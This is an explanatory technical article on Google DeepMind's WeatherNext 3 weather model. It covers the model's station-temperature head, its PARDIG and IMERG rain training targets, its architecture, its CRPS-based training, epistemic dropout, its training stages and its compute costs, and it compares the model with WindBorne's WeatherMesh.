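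When the prototype ran in real time, some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, which led AI-DOP to produce small low-pressure systems that did not exist. Its developers removed these false systems by checking new observations against the model's own previous forecast, much as conventional assimilation does. Rivera reports that the prototype gave a good forecast of late October's storm Boelo three days ahead, though one storm is weak evidence.

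*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists further risks for models that rely only on observations, including data interruptions and changes in how instruments are calibrated. WeatherNext 3 avoids some of these risks by leaving most of the checking to ECMWF, but it must wait for the analysis.

AI-DOP can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving. ECMWF processes new data for it every ten minutes and says hourly or even half-hourly forecasts would be possible in principle. For now, ECMWF runs two versions of the experimental system every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km.

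### Was WeatherNext 3 the first hourly global model?

Google DeepMind's product page, *WeatherNext 3*, calls the model "the first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day". AI-DOP doesn't contradict this claim, because hourly forecasts are only a possibility there. WeatherMesh, a family of AI models from the weather-balloon company WindBorne, is a much stronger counterexample.

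WindBorne (2025) announced WeatherMesh-5c on 1 December 2025, nine months before WeatherNext 3, as "the first continuously updated global weather model". It starts a new forecast every 20 minutes. WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-5c* specification lists 24 ensemble members, a range of 15 days and a delay of about 20 minutes between observation and forecast. This short delay is possible because the model is small. According to WindBorne's release notes, the whole ensemble runs in 16 minutes on eight graphics processors.

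Its successor, WeatherMesh 6, starts its global forecasts every hour. WindBorne's *WeatherMesh 6* documentation describes an ensemble of 128 members that also reaches 15 days. WindBorne makes its own starting state with an AI assimilation system that combines readings from its balloons with data from geostationary satellites, radar and surface stations. The system uses observations from within 15 minutes of the forecast's start, and WindBorne does not have to wait for an outside weather centre's analysis. WindBorne reports a delay of about an hour.

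DeepMind's claim is therefore wrong, unless WindBorne has described its own products very inaccurately. The technical paper is more careful, contrasting the hourly starts with "traditional global models" and citing WeatherMesh 6 among earlier work on AI data assimilation. WeatherMesh 6 uses a 0.25° grid for its global forecasts, while WeatherNext 3 predicts surface weather on a 0.1° grid, so WeatherNext 3 could still be the first AI model to produce hourly global forecasts in that much detail.

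All of WeatherMesh's hourly global forecasts extend to 15 days, while 20 of WeatherNext 3's 24 daily runs stop after 48 hours. WeatherMesh also starts from newer data. It is harder to say whether it is more accurate, because *WeatherNext 3* compares Google's model with WeatherNext 2 and two ECMWF ensembles but not with WeatherMesh.

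## Learning from weather stations and rain estimates

Live satellite images make WeatherNext 3's starting data fresher, but they don't remove the errors the network has learned from ECMWF's data. Google therefore also trained the network to predict temperature and dewpoint readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, as well as two satellite-based estimates of rain and snow.

### Why errors in the analysis reappear in the forecast

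Training lowers the model's forecast error, measured by CRPS, against whatever data Google supplies as the right answer. Suppose the analysis shows rain on six out of ten summer afternoons of a certain kind, while a rain gauge records it on three. The network that scores best in training will forecast a 60% chance of rain on such afternoons, and a bigger network would only get closer to 60%.

ECMWF's rain data are prone to such errors because few rain measurements go into them. As Shalev, Rasp and colleagues explain in *PARDIG* (2026), assimilation corrects the temperature, humidity and wind, and the physics-based model then calculates the rain. Many showers are smaller than a grid square, so the model relies on approximate rules for them. These rules produce too much light rain, too little heavy rain and afternoon showers that start too early. Between 2016 and 2023, ERA5 and HRES showed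 at least 0.1 mm of rain an hour over 17 to 18% of the globe on average, compared with 10 to 11% in IMERG, NASA's satellite estimate. In the Alps, ERA5's daily rain peak comes two to three hours early.

Surface temperature has a different problem, since a single value represents a whole grid square. Google acknowledges that reanalysis "does not always match what you would measure on the ground" and that training on station readings only "partially addresses" this.

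### How the station head works

The station head takes a place and a time and predicts the temperature and dewpoint there, while the rest of the network predicts whole maps. This design suits weather stations because they are scattered irregularly and do not all report every hour. Google trains the head only on places and times for which a reading exists.

The head starts from the network's internal state on the 0.1° grid, which has 1,024 numbers at each point. It uses two versions of this state, from before and after the processor mesh. The earlier version keeps local detail from the inputs. A small convolutional network combines the two versions, using information from neighbouring points as well.

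Next, the head interpolates the result to the requested place by taking a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points. For a place halfway up the square they form and a quarter of the way across from the west, each western point gets 37.5% of the weight and each eastern point gets 12.5%.

The head then adds three facts: the elevation, whether the place is land or sea, and the time within the current six-hour step. A small network turns these facts into a list of 768 numbers. Another small network takes this list together with the interpolated state and produces the temperature and dewpoint. In symbols, *WeatherNext 3* gives the prediction for place $s$ and time offset $\delta t$ as

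$$\mathbf{v}(s,\delta t) = \text{MLP}_{\text{stn}}\Big(\text{Interp}\big(\psi([X^{\text{skip}} \,\|\, \bar{X}]),\, s\big) \,\Big\|\, \mathbf{m}(s,\delta t)\Big).$$

Here $X^{\text{skip}}$ and $\bar{X}$ are the internal states before and after the mesh, $\psi$ is the convolutional network, and $\mathbf{m}$ is the list made from elevation, surface type and time. The double bar joins two lists end to end. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, simple neural network. Each ensemble member has its own internal state, so the head produces 64 predictions for every place.

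In an invented example, a village lies on a valley floor at 600 m, and a mountain hut stands on a ridge at 1,400 m, three kilometres away. A fixed height correction of 6.5 °C per kilometre makes the hut 5.2 °C colder than the village, which is roughly right on a windy afternoon. On a clear, still winter night, cold air drains into the valley, and the village falls to −6 °C while the hut stays at −1 °C. The fixed correction then has the wrong sign. The interpolated state is nearly the same for both places, but it reflects the clear sky and light wind. The final network receives this state along with each place's height, so it can learn that higher ground is colder in some weather and warmer in other weather.

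The head has little other information about the place. At 600 m, it cannot distinguish a hollow where cold air collects from a slope beside it, or a city street from a park, unless the difference appears on the 0.1° grid.

Google uses station readings only as training targets, so today's readings affect the forecast only through ECMWF's analysis. Google keeps the rest of the network fixed while training the head, and the head's predictions do not feed into the next forecast step. Past readings from an airport can therefore improve the temperature forecast for a valley but not the forecast of a storm's path.

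### The station data

Google combines three collections of surface readings. METAR supplies readings from about 5,000 airport stations around the world. Mesonet is a group of dense regional networks, mostly in Europe and North America, with about 15,000 stations in 2024. ICOADS supplies measurements from ships and buoys, averaging about 3,000 an hour in 2024. The combined record goes back to June 2001, but the paper's list of training data includes station readings only from 2016, when the 0.1° ECMWF data begin.

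METAR and Mesonet come with quality flags, which Google used to remove bad readings. ICOADS has none, so Google discarded ship and buoy temperatures below −20 °C or above 40 °C. It then removed any reading in the three collections that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C.

That last filter removes readings from broken thermometers, but it also removes some of the cases most useful for training the station head. If ERA5 had 0 °C for the invented valley on the winter night, the filter would discard the village's −6 °C reading as an error and keep the hut's −1 °C. The paper doesn't mention adjusting for height before this check. Without an adjustment, a station 800 m above or below ERA5's ground would fail the check on an average day. Google did not apply the filter to the test data, so the tests include such cases.

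Google kept the same random 5% of METAR and Mesonet stations out of training throughout, so the network never received any of their readings. Based on 2024 station counts, the 5% is about 250 airports and 750 Mesonet stations. The head's errors at these stations are at most a few percent larger than at the ones it trained on, which shows that it did not simply memorise local quirks.

However, a random selection mostly tests places that have other stations nearby. A held-out station in Bavaria probably has dozens of training stations around it, in similar terrain and weather. Google could have tested how well the head predicts in areas without stations if it had held out every station in a region such as the Alps or Japan, but *WeatherNext 3* reports no such test.

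### What 5 km output means where there are no stations

An early version of the head had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. Few stations report from these areas, and nothing in the training data stopped the head from applying rules it had learned elsewhere.

To correct this, Google added "pseudo-stations". For every hour of training data, it picked 2,000 random locations and filled in the temperature and dewpoint from ERA5 or short HRES forecasts. This greatly reduced the biases without making the forecasts worse at the held-out stations. Even if every real station reported every hour, pseudo-stations would make up about 8% of the total. They have little weight in Germany, where real stations are dense, but may be almost the only training targets in the high Himalayas.

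Where there are no stations, the head learns from the same ECMWF data whose errors the stations are meant to correct. The paper doesn't say what Google measured the biases against. With so few thermometers in these areas, it was probably ECMWF's data. If so, the improvement mainly shows that the head's output now matches ECMWF's data there. The head is still weak in Antarctica, where *WeatherNext 3* describes it as "badly constrained".

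The head still produces a value every 5 km in such places. Google supplies the average height of each 0.05° grid box from a global elevation map, and the share of land from a satellite map of land cover. In a remote mountain range, the fine detail in the forecast comes from the elevation map and a relationship between height and temperature that the head learned mostly in other mountains. This is a reasonable guess, and probably better than one value for a 25 km square, but it hasn't been checked against local measurements. On the open ocean, the height and surface type are the same everywhere, so the 0.05° values can only be a smooth interpolation between the 0.1° points.

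Google DeepMind says on its product page, also called *WeatherNext 3*, that the model's forecasts are more accurate "even in locations the model hasn't encountered in training". The results at held-out stations support this for well-observed regions, but they are much weaker evidence for sparsely observed places, such as a village in Bhutan.

A 5 km grid is still coarse for the Alps. If the invented village and hut fall in the same grid box, the published forecast gives one temperature for both, calculated for a height of perhaps 1,000 m. The head could predict a separate temperature for each, since it accepts any coordinates and height. In Google's tests, querying the head at exact station locations made only a marginal difference, perhaps because most airports are on flat ground.

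### Station head or separate correction

The station head does much the same job as the statistical corrections that weather services apply to finished forecasts. Because Google trains the head with the rest of the network fixed, it resembles these corrections more than the phrase "learning from observations" suggests. The main difference is that a conventional correction usually starts from a few finished forecast values, such as temperature, wind and cloud, while the station head uses the network's internal state. That state may contain useful information that never appears in the published variables.

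The head also covers the whole world in the same run as the forecast, whereas many conventional corrections apply only to the stations they were fitted to. Researchers have developed correction models that work between stations, but these must be trained and run separately.

A correction made for a single station can account for local conditions, such as a thermometer that sits in a frost hollow, while the station head uses the same rules everywhere on Earth. A farmer or airport with years of readings might still do better by correcting the forecast for their own site, and could use the station head's output as the starting point.

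The published tests don't show which approach is more accurate. In the comparisons with station readings, the competing temperature forecasts were adjusted for height but not statistically corrected. These comparisons therefore show how much the head improves on global model output, but not whether it improves on the corrected forecasts that weather services issue. The head predicts only temperature and dewpoint. Google used station wind readings for testing but not for training, so a wind farm operator has as much reason as before to correct the forecasts locally.

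### How IMERG estimates rain

For rain and snow, Google used estimates that cover the globe instead of readings from scattered gauges. The first, IMERG, draws on many satellites. Its best data come from microwave instruments in low orbits, which detect radiation that raindrops emit and ice particles scatter. According to *IMERG precipitation algorithm and the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) Mission* (Tan, 2023), NASA puts these estimates on a 0.1° grid every half hour and calibrates them to a more accurate product that combines radar and microwave measurements.

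Hours can pass between two microwave measurements of the same place. IMERG fills the gaps by shifting the observed rain along its estimated path and by using infrared images of cloud tops. It can easily miss a shower that forms and ends between two satellite passes, and its gap-filling tends to smooth out small storms.

NASA releases an early version after about four hours and a final version after about three and a half months. The final version adjusts the monthly totals over land to match rain gauges. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on the final version, which currently stops at September 2025 because NASA is preparing a new edition.

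### How PARDIG spreads radar measurements over the globe

Google's own estimate, PARDIG, learns from the radar on the core satellite of the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) mission. The radar measures the echoes of its pulses from falling rain and snow, so it detects precipitation much more directly than a picture of cloud tops does. Its data, combined with data from a microwave instrument on the same satellite, give rain rates for patches of ground about 5 km across, within a strip about 245 km wide.

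The satellite measures about 250,000 of these patches an hour, or roughly 1% of the Earth's surface, and passes over any given place only once every few days. Its orbit limits coverage to latitudes between about 67° north and 67° south, the boundaries NASA lists for its own version of the combined data.

Shalev and colleagues trained a network to predict the rain in these patches from data that are available everywhere. For each hour, the network receives four hourly ECMWF states and eight half-hourly satellite mosaics from the surrounding four hours. It is similar to WeatherNext 3 but smaller, lacks the noise that creates ensemble members, and uses the same kind of output as the station head. During training, it predicted rain only at places and times that the radar measured. Google then used it to estimate rain at every point of a 0.1° grid every 15 minutes. The network learned which clouds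 and humidity patterns go with which radar echoes, and it uses those relationships to estimate rain where there was no radar.

Shalev and colleagues tried adding IMERG to the network's inputs, but the estimates became worse when compared with independent measurements. All of the training patches lie beneath the GPM satellite, whose microwave instrument also feeds IMERG, so IMERG is most accurate in those patches. The network therefore learned to rely on it too heavily everywhere else.

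PARDIG first estimates the probability of each of 14 ranges of rain rate. Training it to predict a single number would have rewarded blurring, with drizzle in place of a possible downpour. The program then converts the probabilities into one rate. Let $E_k$ be the probability that it is raining at rate $b_k$ or more, and $\tau_k$ the probability required to accept that rate. The program finds the highest rate that passes and moves part of the way to the next one:

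$$r = b_k + \alpha\,(b_{k+1} - b_k), \qquad \alpha = \frac{u}{u + w}.$$

Here $u$ is how far the accepted rate's probability exceeds the required probability, and $w$ is how far the next rate's probability falls below it.

The required probability is 32% for both 1 and 1.6 mm/h. If the network gives a 40% chance of at least 1 mm/h and a 30% chance of at least 1.6 mm/h, then $\alpha = 0.08/(0.08+0.02) = 0.8$ and the estimate is about 1.5 mm/h. Requiring 50% would have given an estimate below 1 mm/h. For 25 mm/h, the required probability is only 16%, since the network rarely gives a high probability of such heavy rain in one spot. Shalev and colleagues chose the required probabilities so that light and heavy rain occur about as often in PARDIG as in the radar data.

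### What Google has published about PARDIG since September

When WeatherNext 3 came out, Google had described PARDIG only briefly and promised a paper, which appeared in November. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) announced on 13 November that the data were open. The released version of SatWeave, the satellite mosaic, has 17 channels, and WeatherNext 3 uses 11 of them.

The paper tests PARDIG against ground radar and rain gauges, neither of which was used to train it. The table below gives the critical success index (1 is a perfect score) for hourly rain over the mainland United States from 2016 to 2023. MSWEP is a dataset from the company GloH2O that blends satellite, reanalysis and gauge data.

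| Dataset | At least 1 mm/h | At least 4 mm/h | At least 25 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| MSWEP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| IMERG, final version | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| HRES | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

PARDIG also came first over Europe and Japan, and its scores held up in 2024 and 2025, after its training period. Against 36,678 rain gauges worldwide, it beat IMERG at 90% of sites. Google ran these tests itself, but the margins are large and the reference data are independent, so PARDIG is very probably a better training target than ECMWF's rain data. It is still far from perfect. A score of 0.12 means that when either PARDIG or the radar showed a cloudburst at a given place and hour, both showed one only about an eighth of the time.

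Training on the better target seems to improve the forecasts. WeatherNext 3 produces all three of its rain forecasts with the same network. Six hours ahead, the forecast trained on PARDIG had about 15% lower CRPS against US radar than the one trained on IMERG, and 30% lower than the one trained on ECMWF's rain.

Anyone can now use PARDIG under a licence that requires only attribution. One version runs from 2016 to the present, with new estimates arriving about two to eight hours after the time they cover. A second version uses older satellite data to cover 1999 to 2023, but it underestimates rainfall before 2008. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on a slightly earlier internal version, so the public data are close but not identical to the model's training target.

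In September, Google said that neither PARDIG nor IMERG was available quickly enough to use as an input at the start of a forecast. A future model may be able to use the live version of PARDIG, but the gain could be small because PARDIG is derived from satellite images and ECMWF data that WeatherNext 3 already receives.

PARDIG has its own errors, which WeatherNext 3 can inherit. The GPM radar is poor at detecting drizzle and light snow, which may be why PARDIG has too little winter precipitation in the Alps compared with summer. IMERG was more accurate than PARDIG at about 5% of the rain gauges, mainly in high mountains such as the Rockies and the Alps. From about 50° latitude towards the poles, PARDIG has less rain and snow than any of the other datasets, and beyond 67° it has no radar data to learn from. Google labels the forecast trained on it "experimental satellite-radar precipitation".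 For snow in northern Norway, the ECMWF-trained forecast might be the better choice, but *WeatherNext 3* doesn't compare the three versions by region or season.

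## Changes to the network and its training

WeatherNext 3 handles two grids, satellite images, three kinds of rain data and scattered station readings in a single network. Google kept the FGN design, in which random noise fed into the network produces the ensemble members, but changed how data enter and leave the network. It also enlarged the network, halved the number of separately trained copies and added older training data.

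### One six-hour step through the network

At each step, the network receives two six-hour windows of weather on two grids. The 0.25° grid has every gridded variable, including the 78 upper-air fields and a coarser copy of the satellite images. The 0.1° grid has only the surface variables and the images in full detail. Both grids also include inputs that don't need to be forecast, such as land height, coastlines, the time of day and the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere.

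A small network converts the values at each grid point separately into 1,024 numbers. The coarse and fine grids each have their own encoder, which passes this information from the grid points to nearby nodes of the processor mesh. The mesh has 40,962 nodes, as in WeatherNext 2. Every node gets one list of 1,024 numbers from each grid, and the model adds the two lists number by number.

From here on, the two grids share one description of the atmosphere. The processor, a graph transformer, updates each node's list 32 times, each time using the lists of its neighbours. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour in a given situation. For example, the processor can use both a front in the surface data and the jet stream above it in the upper-air data to predict where the front will go.

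Each grid also has its own decoder, which passes the results from the mesh nodes back to the grid points. The network adds these results to a copy of the grid's internal state from before the processor ran, and another small network converts the sum into forecast values.

For most variables that are both input and output, the network predicts the change since the latest input. If the temperature is 14 °C now and 11 °C six hours later, the correct output is −3 °C. The network therefore does not have to reproduce a map it already has. For satellite images, it predicts the full values instead of the changes.

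Separate encoders map the 0.1° surface data and the 0.25° upper-air fields onto a shared mesh, so Google does not have to put them on one grid. Moving the surface data to 0.25° would discard detail, and interpolating the upper-air fields to 0.1° would turn 81 million numbers into 506 million without adding information. Google can also add a data source that uses another grid with a new encoder and decoder, but must train the network to use it.

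The mesh is a bottleneck. Its nodes hold about 42 million numbers in total, up from 31 million in WeatherNext 2, but the model has to produce over a billion numbers for each six-hour step.

### A larger network on several chips

Google increased the network's internal width, the length of the list at each node, from 768 to 1,024 numbers. It also increased the processor's depth from 24 to 32 layers. Most parameters in such a network sit in matrices that turn one list into another of similar length, so their number grows with the square of the width. It grows in direct proportion to the depth. Together, the two changes give

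$$\left(\frac{1024}{768}\right)^2 \times \frac{32}{24} \approx 2.37$$

times as many parameters. Alet and colleagues give about 180 million for each WeatherNext 2 network, which implies roughly 430 million for each WeatherNext 3 network. *WeatherNext 3* doesn't state the actual number. It could be somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out the second set of encoders and decoders and the station head.

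The total number of parameters grew much less than the size of each network. WeatherNext 2 has four networks of 180 million parameters, or 720 million in total, while WeatherNext 3 has two of 430 million, or about 850 million. Google mostly moved the model's capacity into fewer, larger networks.

Memory is a problem at this size. The internal state on the 0.1° grid alone has 6.6 billion numbers, or about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. The network needs several such states, and training also requires keeping intermediate results for two ensemble members over up to eight forecast steps.

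Google therefore splits the mesh across several chips, by default according to longitude, so one chip might hold the nodes over the Atlantic and another those over the Pacific. Because communication between chips is slow compared with calculation on one chip, the program sorts the connections from grid to mesh so that each chip can handle its own. Only the transfer from the mesh back to the grid needs communication among all the chips.

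### Why training uses a different CRPS from testing

As in WeatherNext 2, Google trains the network on pairs of forecasts scored with the fair CRPS. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a target $y$, this is

$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac{|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

The all-pairs version, which Google uses to test the finished ensemble, would subtract only a quarter of $|x_1-x_2|$. In training, this would give the network too little credit for spread. Suppose the real outcomes follow a bell curve and the network has its centre right, so it only has to learn the width. If $s$ is the forecast's standard deviation divided by the true one, the average score is proportional to

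$$\sqrt{1+s^2} - \frac{c\,s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad s = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2-c^2}}.$$

In the fair version, $c$ is 1, so the best width equals the true width. In the all-pairs version with $m$ members, $c$ is $(m-1)/m$. With two members, the best width is only 38% of the true width, so the network would learn to be badly overconfident. With 64 members, the best width is 97% of the true width.

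In testing, the all-pairs version is useful because it measures the ensemble that users get, rather than an infinitely large one. For a well-calibrated ensemble of 64 members, its score is about 1.6% higher (worse) than the fair version's. Google makes an exception for ECMWF's ENS on the 0.1° grid, for which it downloaded only 48 members and used the fair version, giving ENS a small advantage in those comparisons.

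### How much each kind of data counts

Weather stations would barely affect a simple average of the error over all the training data, because an hour of readings covers about 20,000 stations, while one map has 6.48 million points. The training program therefore averages the error separately for each kind of data, over the places and times where that data exists, and then multiplies each average by a weight.

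| Training target | Weight |
|---|---|
| Upper-air temperature, humidity, vertical motion and each wind component | 1.0 each, adjusted by height |
| Upper-air geopotential | 0.2, adjusted by height |
| 2 m temperature from ECMWF | 0.5 |
| Each wind component at 10 m and 100 m | 0.025 |
| ECMWF rain, 2 m dewpoint, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature and each cloud variable | 0.05 each |
| PARDIG rain and snow | 0.75 |
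| IMERG rain and snow | 0.543 |
| Each satellite channel | 0.05 |
| Cyclone existence, maximum wind and minimum pressure | 20 each |
| Measures of cyclone size | 2 each |

PARDIG, Google's own rain estimate, has 15 times the weight of ECMWF's, so errors against it have much more influence on the shared network. Cyclones occupy few points on the map, and without their very large weights those points would probably count for little. Surface wind has a surprisingly low weight for a product that Google offers to wind farms, but its forecasts aren't necessarily poor, because surface wind depends heavily on pressure and on the wind higher up. Google doesn't explain in the paper how it chose the weights.

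Geopotential may have a low weight to limit overfitting, in which the network learns its training data too closely. Alet and colleagues had already halved this weight in WeatherNext 2 for that reason when they enlarged the network.

Station temperature and dewpoint each have a weight of 1.0, but these weights don't affect training on the other variables in the table, because Google trains the station head while the rest of the network is frozen.

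### A global average for rain and cloud

When each place is scored separately, a network can score well with forecasts that are unrealistic as a whole. If every region of the world had an even chance of being wet or dry tomorrow, independently of the others, a network could make half its ensemble members wet everywhere and the other half dry everywhere. The odds would be right at every point, so the pointwise CRPS would not penalize these forecasts, but no member would have a believable amount of rain for the whole planet.

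Google saw a milder form of this in rain and cloud cover, where individual members tended to have too much or too little across the whole globe. Google fixed the problem by averaging each member's map over the globe and calculating a second CRPS from the averages. This extra term has 0.3 times the weight of the variable's ordinary term. It penalizes a member that is too wet everywhere, even if the member's value at each point is plausible.

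GEM-3, another AI weather model, uses a more general remedy. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes its training score, which combines the fair CRPS at each grid point with a CRPS for waves of different sizes around the globe. The global average is the largest-scale part of such a breakdown, so Google's term corrects the global total but does not directly correct, for example, an ensemble member that is too wet over all of Europe and too dry over all of Asia.

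Google also tried the global term on the station outputs but left it out because it made patterns from the mesh more visible. Individual station-head members can still be too warm or too cold worldwide.

### Two networks and epistemic dropout

WeatherNext 2 used four separately trained networks, which helped its ensemble represent uncertainty about the network itself (epistemic uncertainty). WeatherNext 3 has only two, and Google makes up for the lost variety with a method it calls epistemic dropout.

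Dropout switches off a random selection of the signals inside a network. Each selection, called a mask, leaves a slightly different network. Many developers use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few signals, but Google also uses it when making forecasts.

In training, both members get the same mask, so only the noise makes them differ. In forecasting, the program draws a new mask for every member at every six-hour step. *WeatherNext 3* explains that the masks are handled differently because a network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather. Training with the fair CRPS fits the ensemble's spread to those smaller errors, which leaves the ensemble overconfident in real use.

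The two training members share a mask, so the noise has to produce all the spread that fits the training data. In real forecasts, the members have separate masks, which add some more spread. If the training members also had different masks, the masks would produce part of the spread during training, and the network would learn to produce less from the noise. The total spread would then still fit only the training data.

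For example, suppose the network's typical temperature error is 1.0 °C on training days and 1.1 °C on new days. The network would learn to produce a spread of about 1.0 °C from the noise alone. Independent sources of spread add by their squares, so masks that contribute 0.46 °C would bring the total to $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.46^2} \approx 1.1$ °C. But training doesn't guarantee that the masks contribute the right amount. That depends partly on the share of signals Google switches off, which the paper doesn't give.

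Other developers have instead used dropout to represent the randomness in the weather, which FGN represents with its noise vector. *WeatherNext 3* cites two such models from 2026, U-Cast and Otter Weather.

A mask probably can't fully replace a separate network. In WeatherNext 2, each member used the same network for all 60 steps, so if one network moved storms slightly too fast, its members would do so for the whole 15 days. WeatherNext 3's masks change every six hours, so their effects may partly cancel out. Google says dropout "proved important in preserving ensemble spread", but publishes no comparison of the model with and without it.

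With two networks instead of four, a faulty network would also affect more of the ensemble. While developing WeatherNext 2, Alet and colleagues found that one of their networks produced some unstable forecasts, and they replaced it with a newly trained one. If they had missed it, a quarter of the ensemble would have come from the faulty network, compared with half if there were two networks with equal shares.

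### The ten training stages

Google trains each network in ten stages, mostly on coarse maps because these take less computation. A 1° grid has about 65,000 points, a hundredth as many as a 0.1° grid. In the table, an update is one adjustment of the network's parameters, based on 64 training examples.

| Stage | Grid | Updates | What Google trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° | 400,000 | Core network, in 12-hour steps |
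| 2 | 1° | 100,000 | Core network, in six-hour steps |
| 3 | 0.25° | 32,000 | Core network |
| 4 | 0.25° | 5,000 | New cyclone outputs only |
| 5 | 0.25° | 20,000 | Core network and cyclone outputs |
| 6 | 0.25° and 0.1° | 8,000 | Core network and cyclone outputs |
| 7 | 0.25° and 0.1° | 9,000 | The same, over 2 to 7 forecast steps |
| 8 | 0.25° and 0.1° | 12,000 | Station head only |
| 9 | 0.25° and 0.1° | 1,000 | Core network and cyclone outputs, over 8 forecast steps |
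| 10 | 0.25° and 0.1° | 4,000 | Station head only |

The first three training stages use the same grids and numbers of updates as WeatherNext 2. About 85% of the 591,000 updates are at 1°, and only 18,000 (3%) train the core network with the 0.1° grid. The network therefore learns most of its general weather behaviour from maps on which the Alps are only a few points across, and learns to add local detail near the end of training.

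Without a correction, changing the grid in the middle of training would disrupt the network. When the grid becomes finer, each mesh node receives messages from more grid points, and the sum of those messages suddenly grows. In WeatherNext 2, moving from the 1° grid to the 0.25° grid gave 16 times as many grid points but only four times as many mesh nodes, so Alet and colleagues divided the sum by four. Google makes the same correction in WeatherNext 3 and reports a divisor of 25 for the 0.1° grid. That number would make sense if Google counts from the original 1° grid, since there are then 100 times as many grid points and four times as many nodes.

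New outputs start with random parameters, and their large early errors could damage a network that already works. Google therefore trains the cyclone outputs alone for 5,000 updates before letting them affect the rest of the network. The station head never affects the other parts. Google trains it in stage 8, improves the core network in stage 9, and then adjusts the station head to the improved network in stage 10.

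In stages 7 and 9, the network is trained to make longer forecasts from its own output, as WeatherNext 2's networks were. Alet and colleagues found that without this training, roughly one 15-day forecast in a thousand broke down into physically impossible patterns. They found no such cases with it. In GEM-3, which can use time steps of different lengths, such training improved stability most when the steps were short.

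WeatherNext 3 can also predict impossible values, such as 101% cloud cover. That value is only slightly wrong, but the training data contained no such inputs, so the next forecast step may push it further out of range. Google saw some points become more and more unrealistic this way. Its program now limits cloud cover to between 0 and 100% after each step, and sets any negative humidity, sunlight or rain to zero.

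### Older data and missing inputs

WeatherNext 3 trains on ERA5 data from 1959 to 2015 and ECMWF's operational data from 2016 onwards, and a training example can begin at any hour. This gives about 560,000 possible starting times before 2023, compared with 57,000 in WeatherNext 2's six-hourly ERA5 data, which began in 1979. The amount of information grows by less than the number of starting times, because the weather at 13:00 is much like the weather at 12:00. The years before 1979 add 20 years of storms, droughts and heatwaves, but they are less reliable because far fewer satellite measurements exist for them and ERA5 has to rely more on ECMWF's model.

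If the program picks all years equally often, 89% of the examples in the first three stages come from years without satellite images, and Google fills in average values for the missing images. The stages with the 0.1° grid use only data from 2016 onwards, so the network always has images to learn from in those stages.

The network can use rain from the previous steps as input, but it has none at the start of a forecast. Google prepares it for this by randomly hiding rain inputs during training. For each kind of rain data, Google hides the whole input in 90% of cases, supplies only the part that would be available at the second step in 2%, and supplies everything in the remaining 8%. It treats the sunlight totals from ECMWF the same way.

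These proportions are almost the reverse of those in a 15-day forecast, where only the first of 60 steps has no rain input. Google gives no reason for them. Hiding the input so often may stop the network from depending on it. That would be useful because, after the first step, the only rain input is the network's own forecast.

Google also changed which ECMWF rain data the network learns to predict. For data from 2016 onwards, WeatherNext 3 replaces ERA5's rain with rain from short HRES forecasts, which Google converts from running totals into hourly and six-hourly amounts.

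### Training cut-off dates

Through stage 8, Google trains the model only on data up to the end of 2022. It adds later data in stages 9 and 10, so it can bring the model up to date with 5,000 training updates, less than 1% of the total. Google made several versions this way. The version for the main tests, which cover 2024, was trained on data up to the end of 2023, and the production version on data up to 30 June 2026.

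The production version's late cut-off matters because ECMWF switched to a new version of its forecasting software, cycle 50r1, on 12 May 2026. WeatherNext 3 now starts from data that this software produces, and the new software's errors may differ from the old version's. To get more examples, Google also trained on experimental output from the new software for 20 January to 11 May.

The core network can't have learned much from these examples. It is trained on them only in the 1,000 updates of stage 9, where the peak learning rate is 700 times lower than in stage 1, so the adjustments are very small. If the program picks all dates since 2016 equally often, about 2,700 of the 64,000 examples in that stage come from the new software. The station head has another 4,000 updates to adapt.

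The production version of WeatherNext 2 was not trained on data from the new software. *WeatherNext 3* gives the cut-off for that version's training data as the end of 2025 in one place and the end of 2024 in another, but both dates are too early to include data from the new software.

### What training and forecasting cost

Each of WeatherNext 3's two networks took about 6.7 days to train on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, using an average of about 370 chips at a time. Together they used about 4.8 chip-years on the TPUv4 and 8.9 chip-years on the newer TPU7x, where a chip-year is one chip working for a year. Each of WeatherNext 2's four networks took about three days and 490 chip-days to train, for a total of 5.4 chip-years. Chip time therefore rose about 2.5-fold. The amount of calculation probably rose more, because most of WeatherNext 3's chip time was on the TPU7x, which is much faster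 than the chips that trained WeatherNext 2.

The increase is far greater for forecasting, and here both papers give times for the same chip, the TPUv5p.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-day member | Just under 1 minute on one chip | 6.3 minutes on four chips |
| Chip time per member | Just under 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| Chip time for 64 members | About 1 hour | About 27 hours |

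WeatherNext 3 needs roughly 25 times as much chip time as WeatherNext 2. The larger processor explains a factor of only about 2.4. Much of the rest presumably comes from the 0.1° grid, since the encoders and decoders now handle seven times as many points, each with a longer list of numbers. The increase more than cancels the eightfold speedup that Google advertised for WeatherNext 2, and WeatherNext 3 takes about three times as much chip time per member as GenCast did.

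The members can run in parallel, so Google could finish all 64 in about 50 minutes with 32 chips, or in just over six minutes with 256. If computing time depends only on the number of forecast steps, the four 15-day runs and twenty 48-hour runs in Google's daily schedule take about 180 chip-hours, enough to keep seven or eight chips running all day. WeatherNext 2's four daily runs took about four chip-hours in total.

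Extending all 24 runs to 15 days would take about 27 chips instead. That is not many for Google, so chip time is unlikely to be the main reason for the 48-hour limit. The volume of data may matter more, because a 15-day ensemble contains over four trillion numbers.

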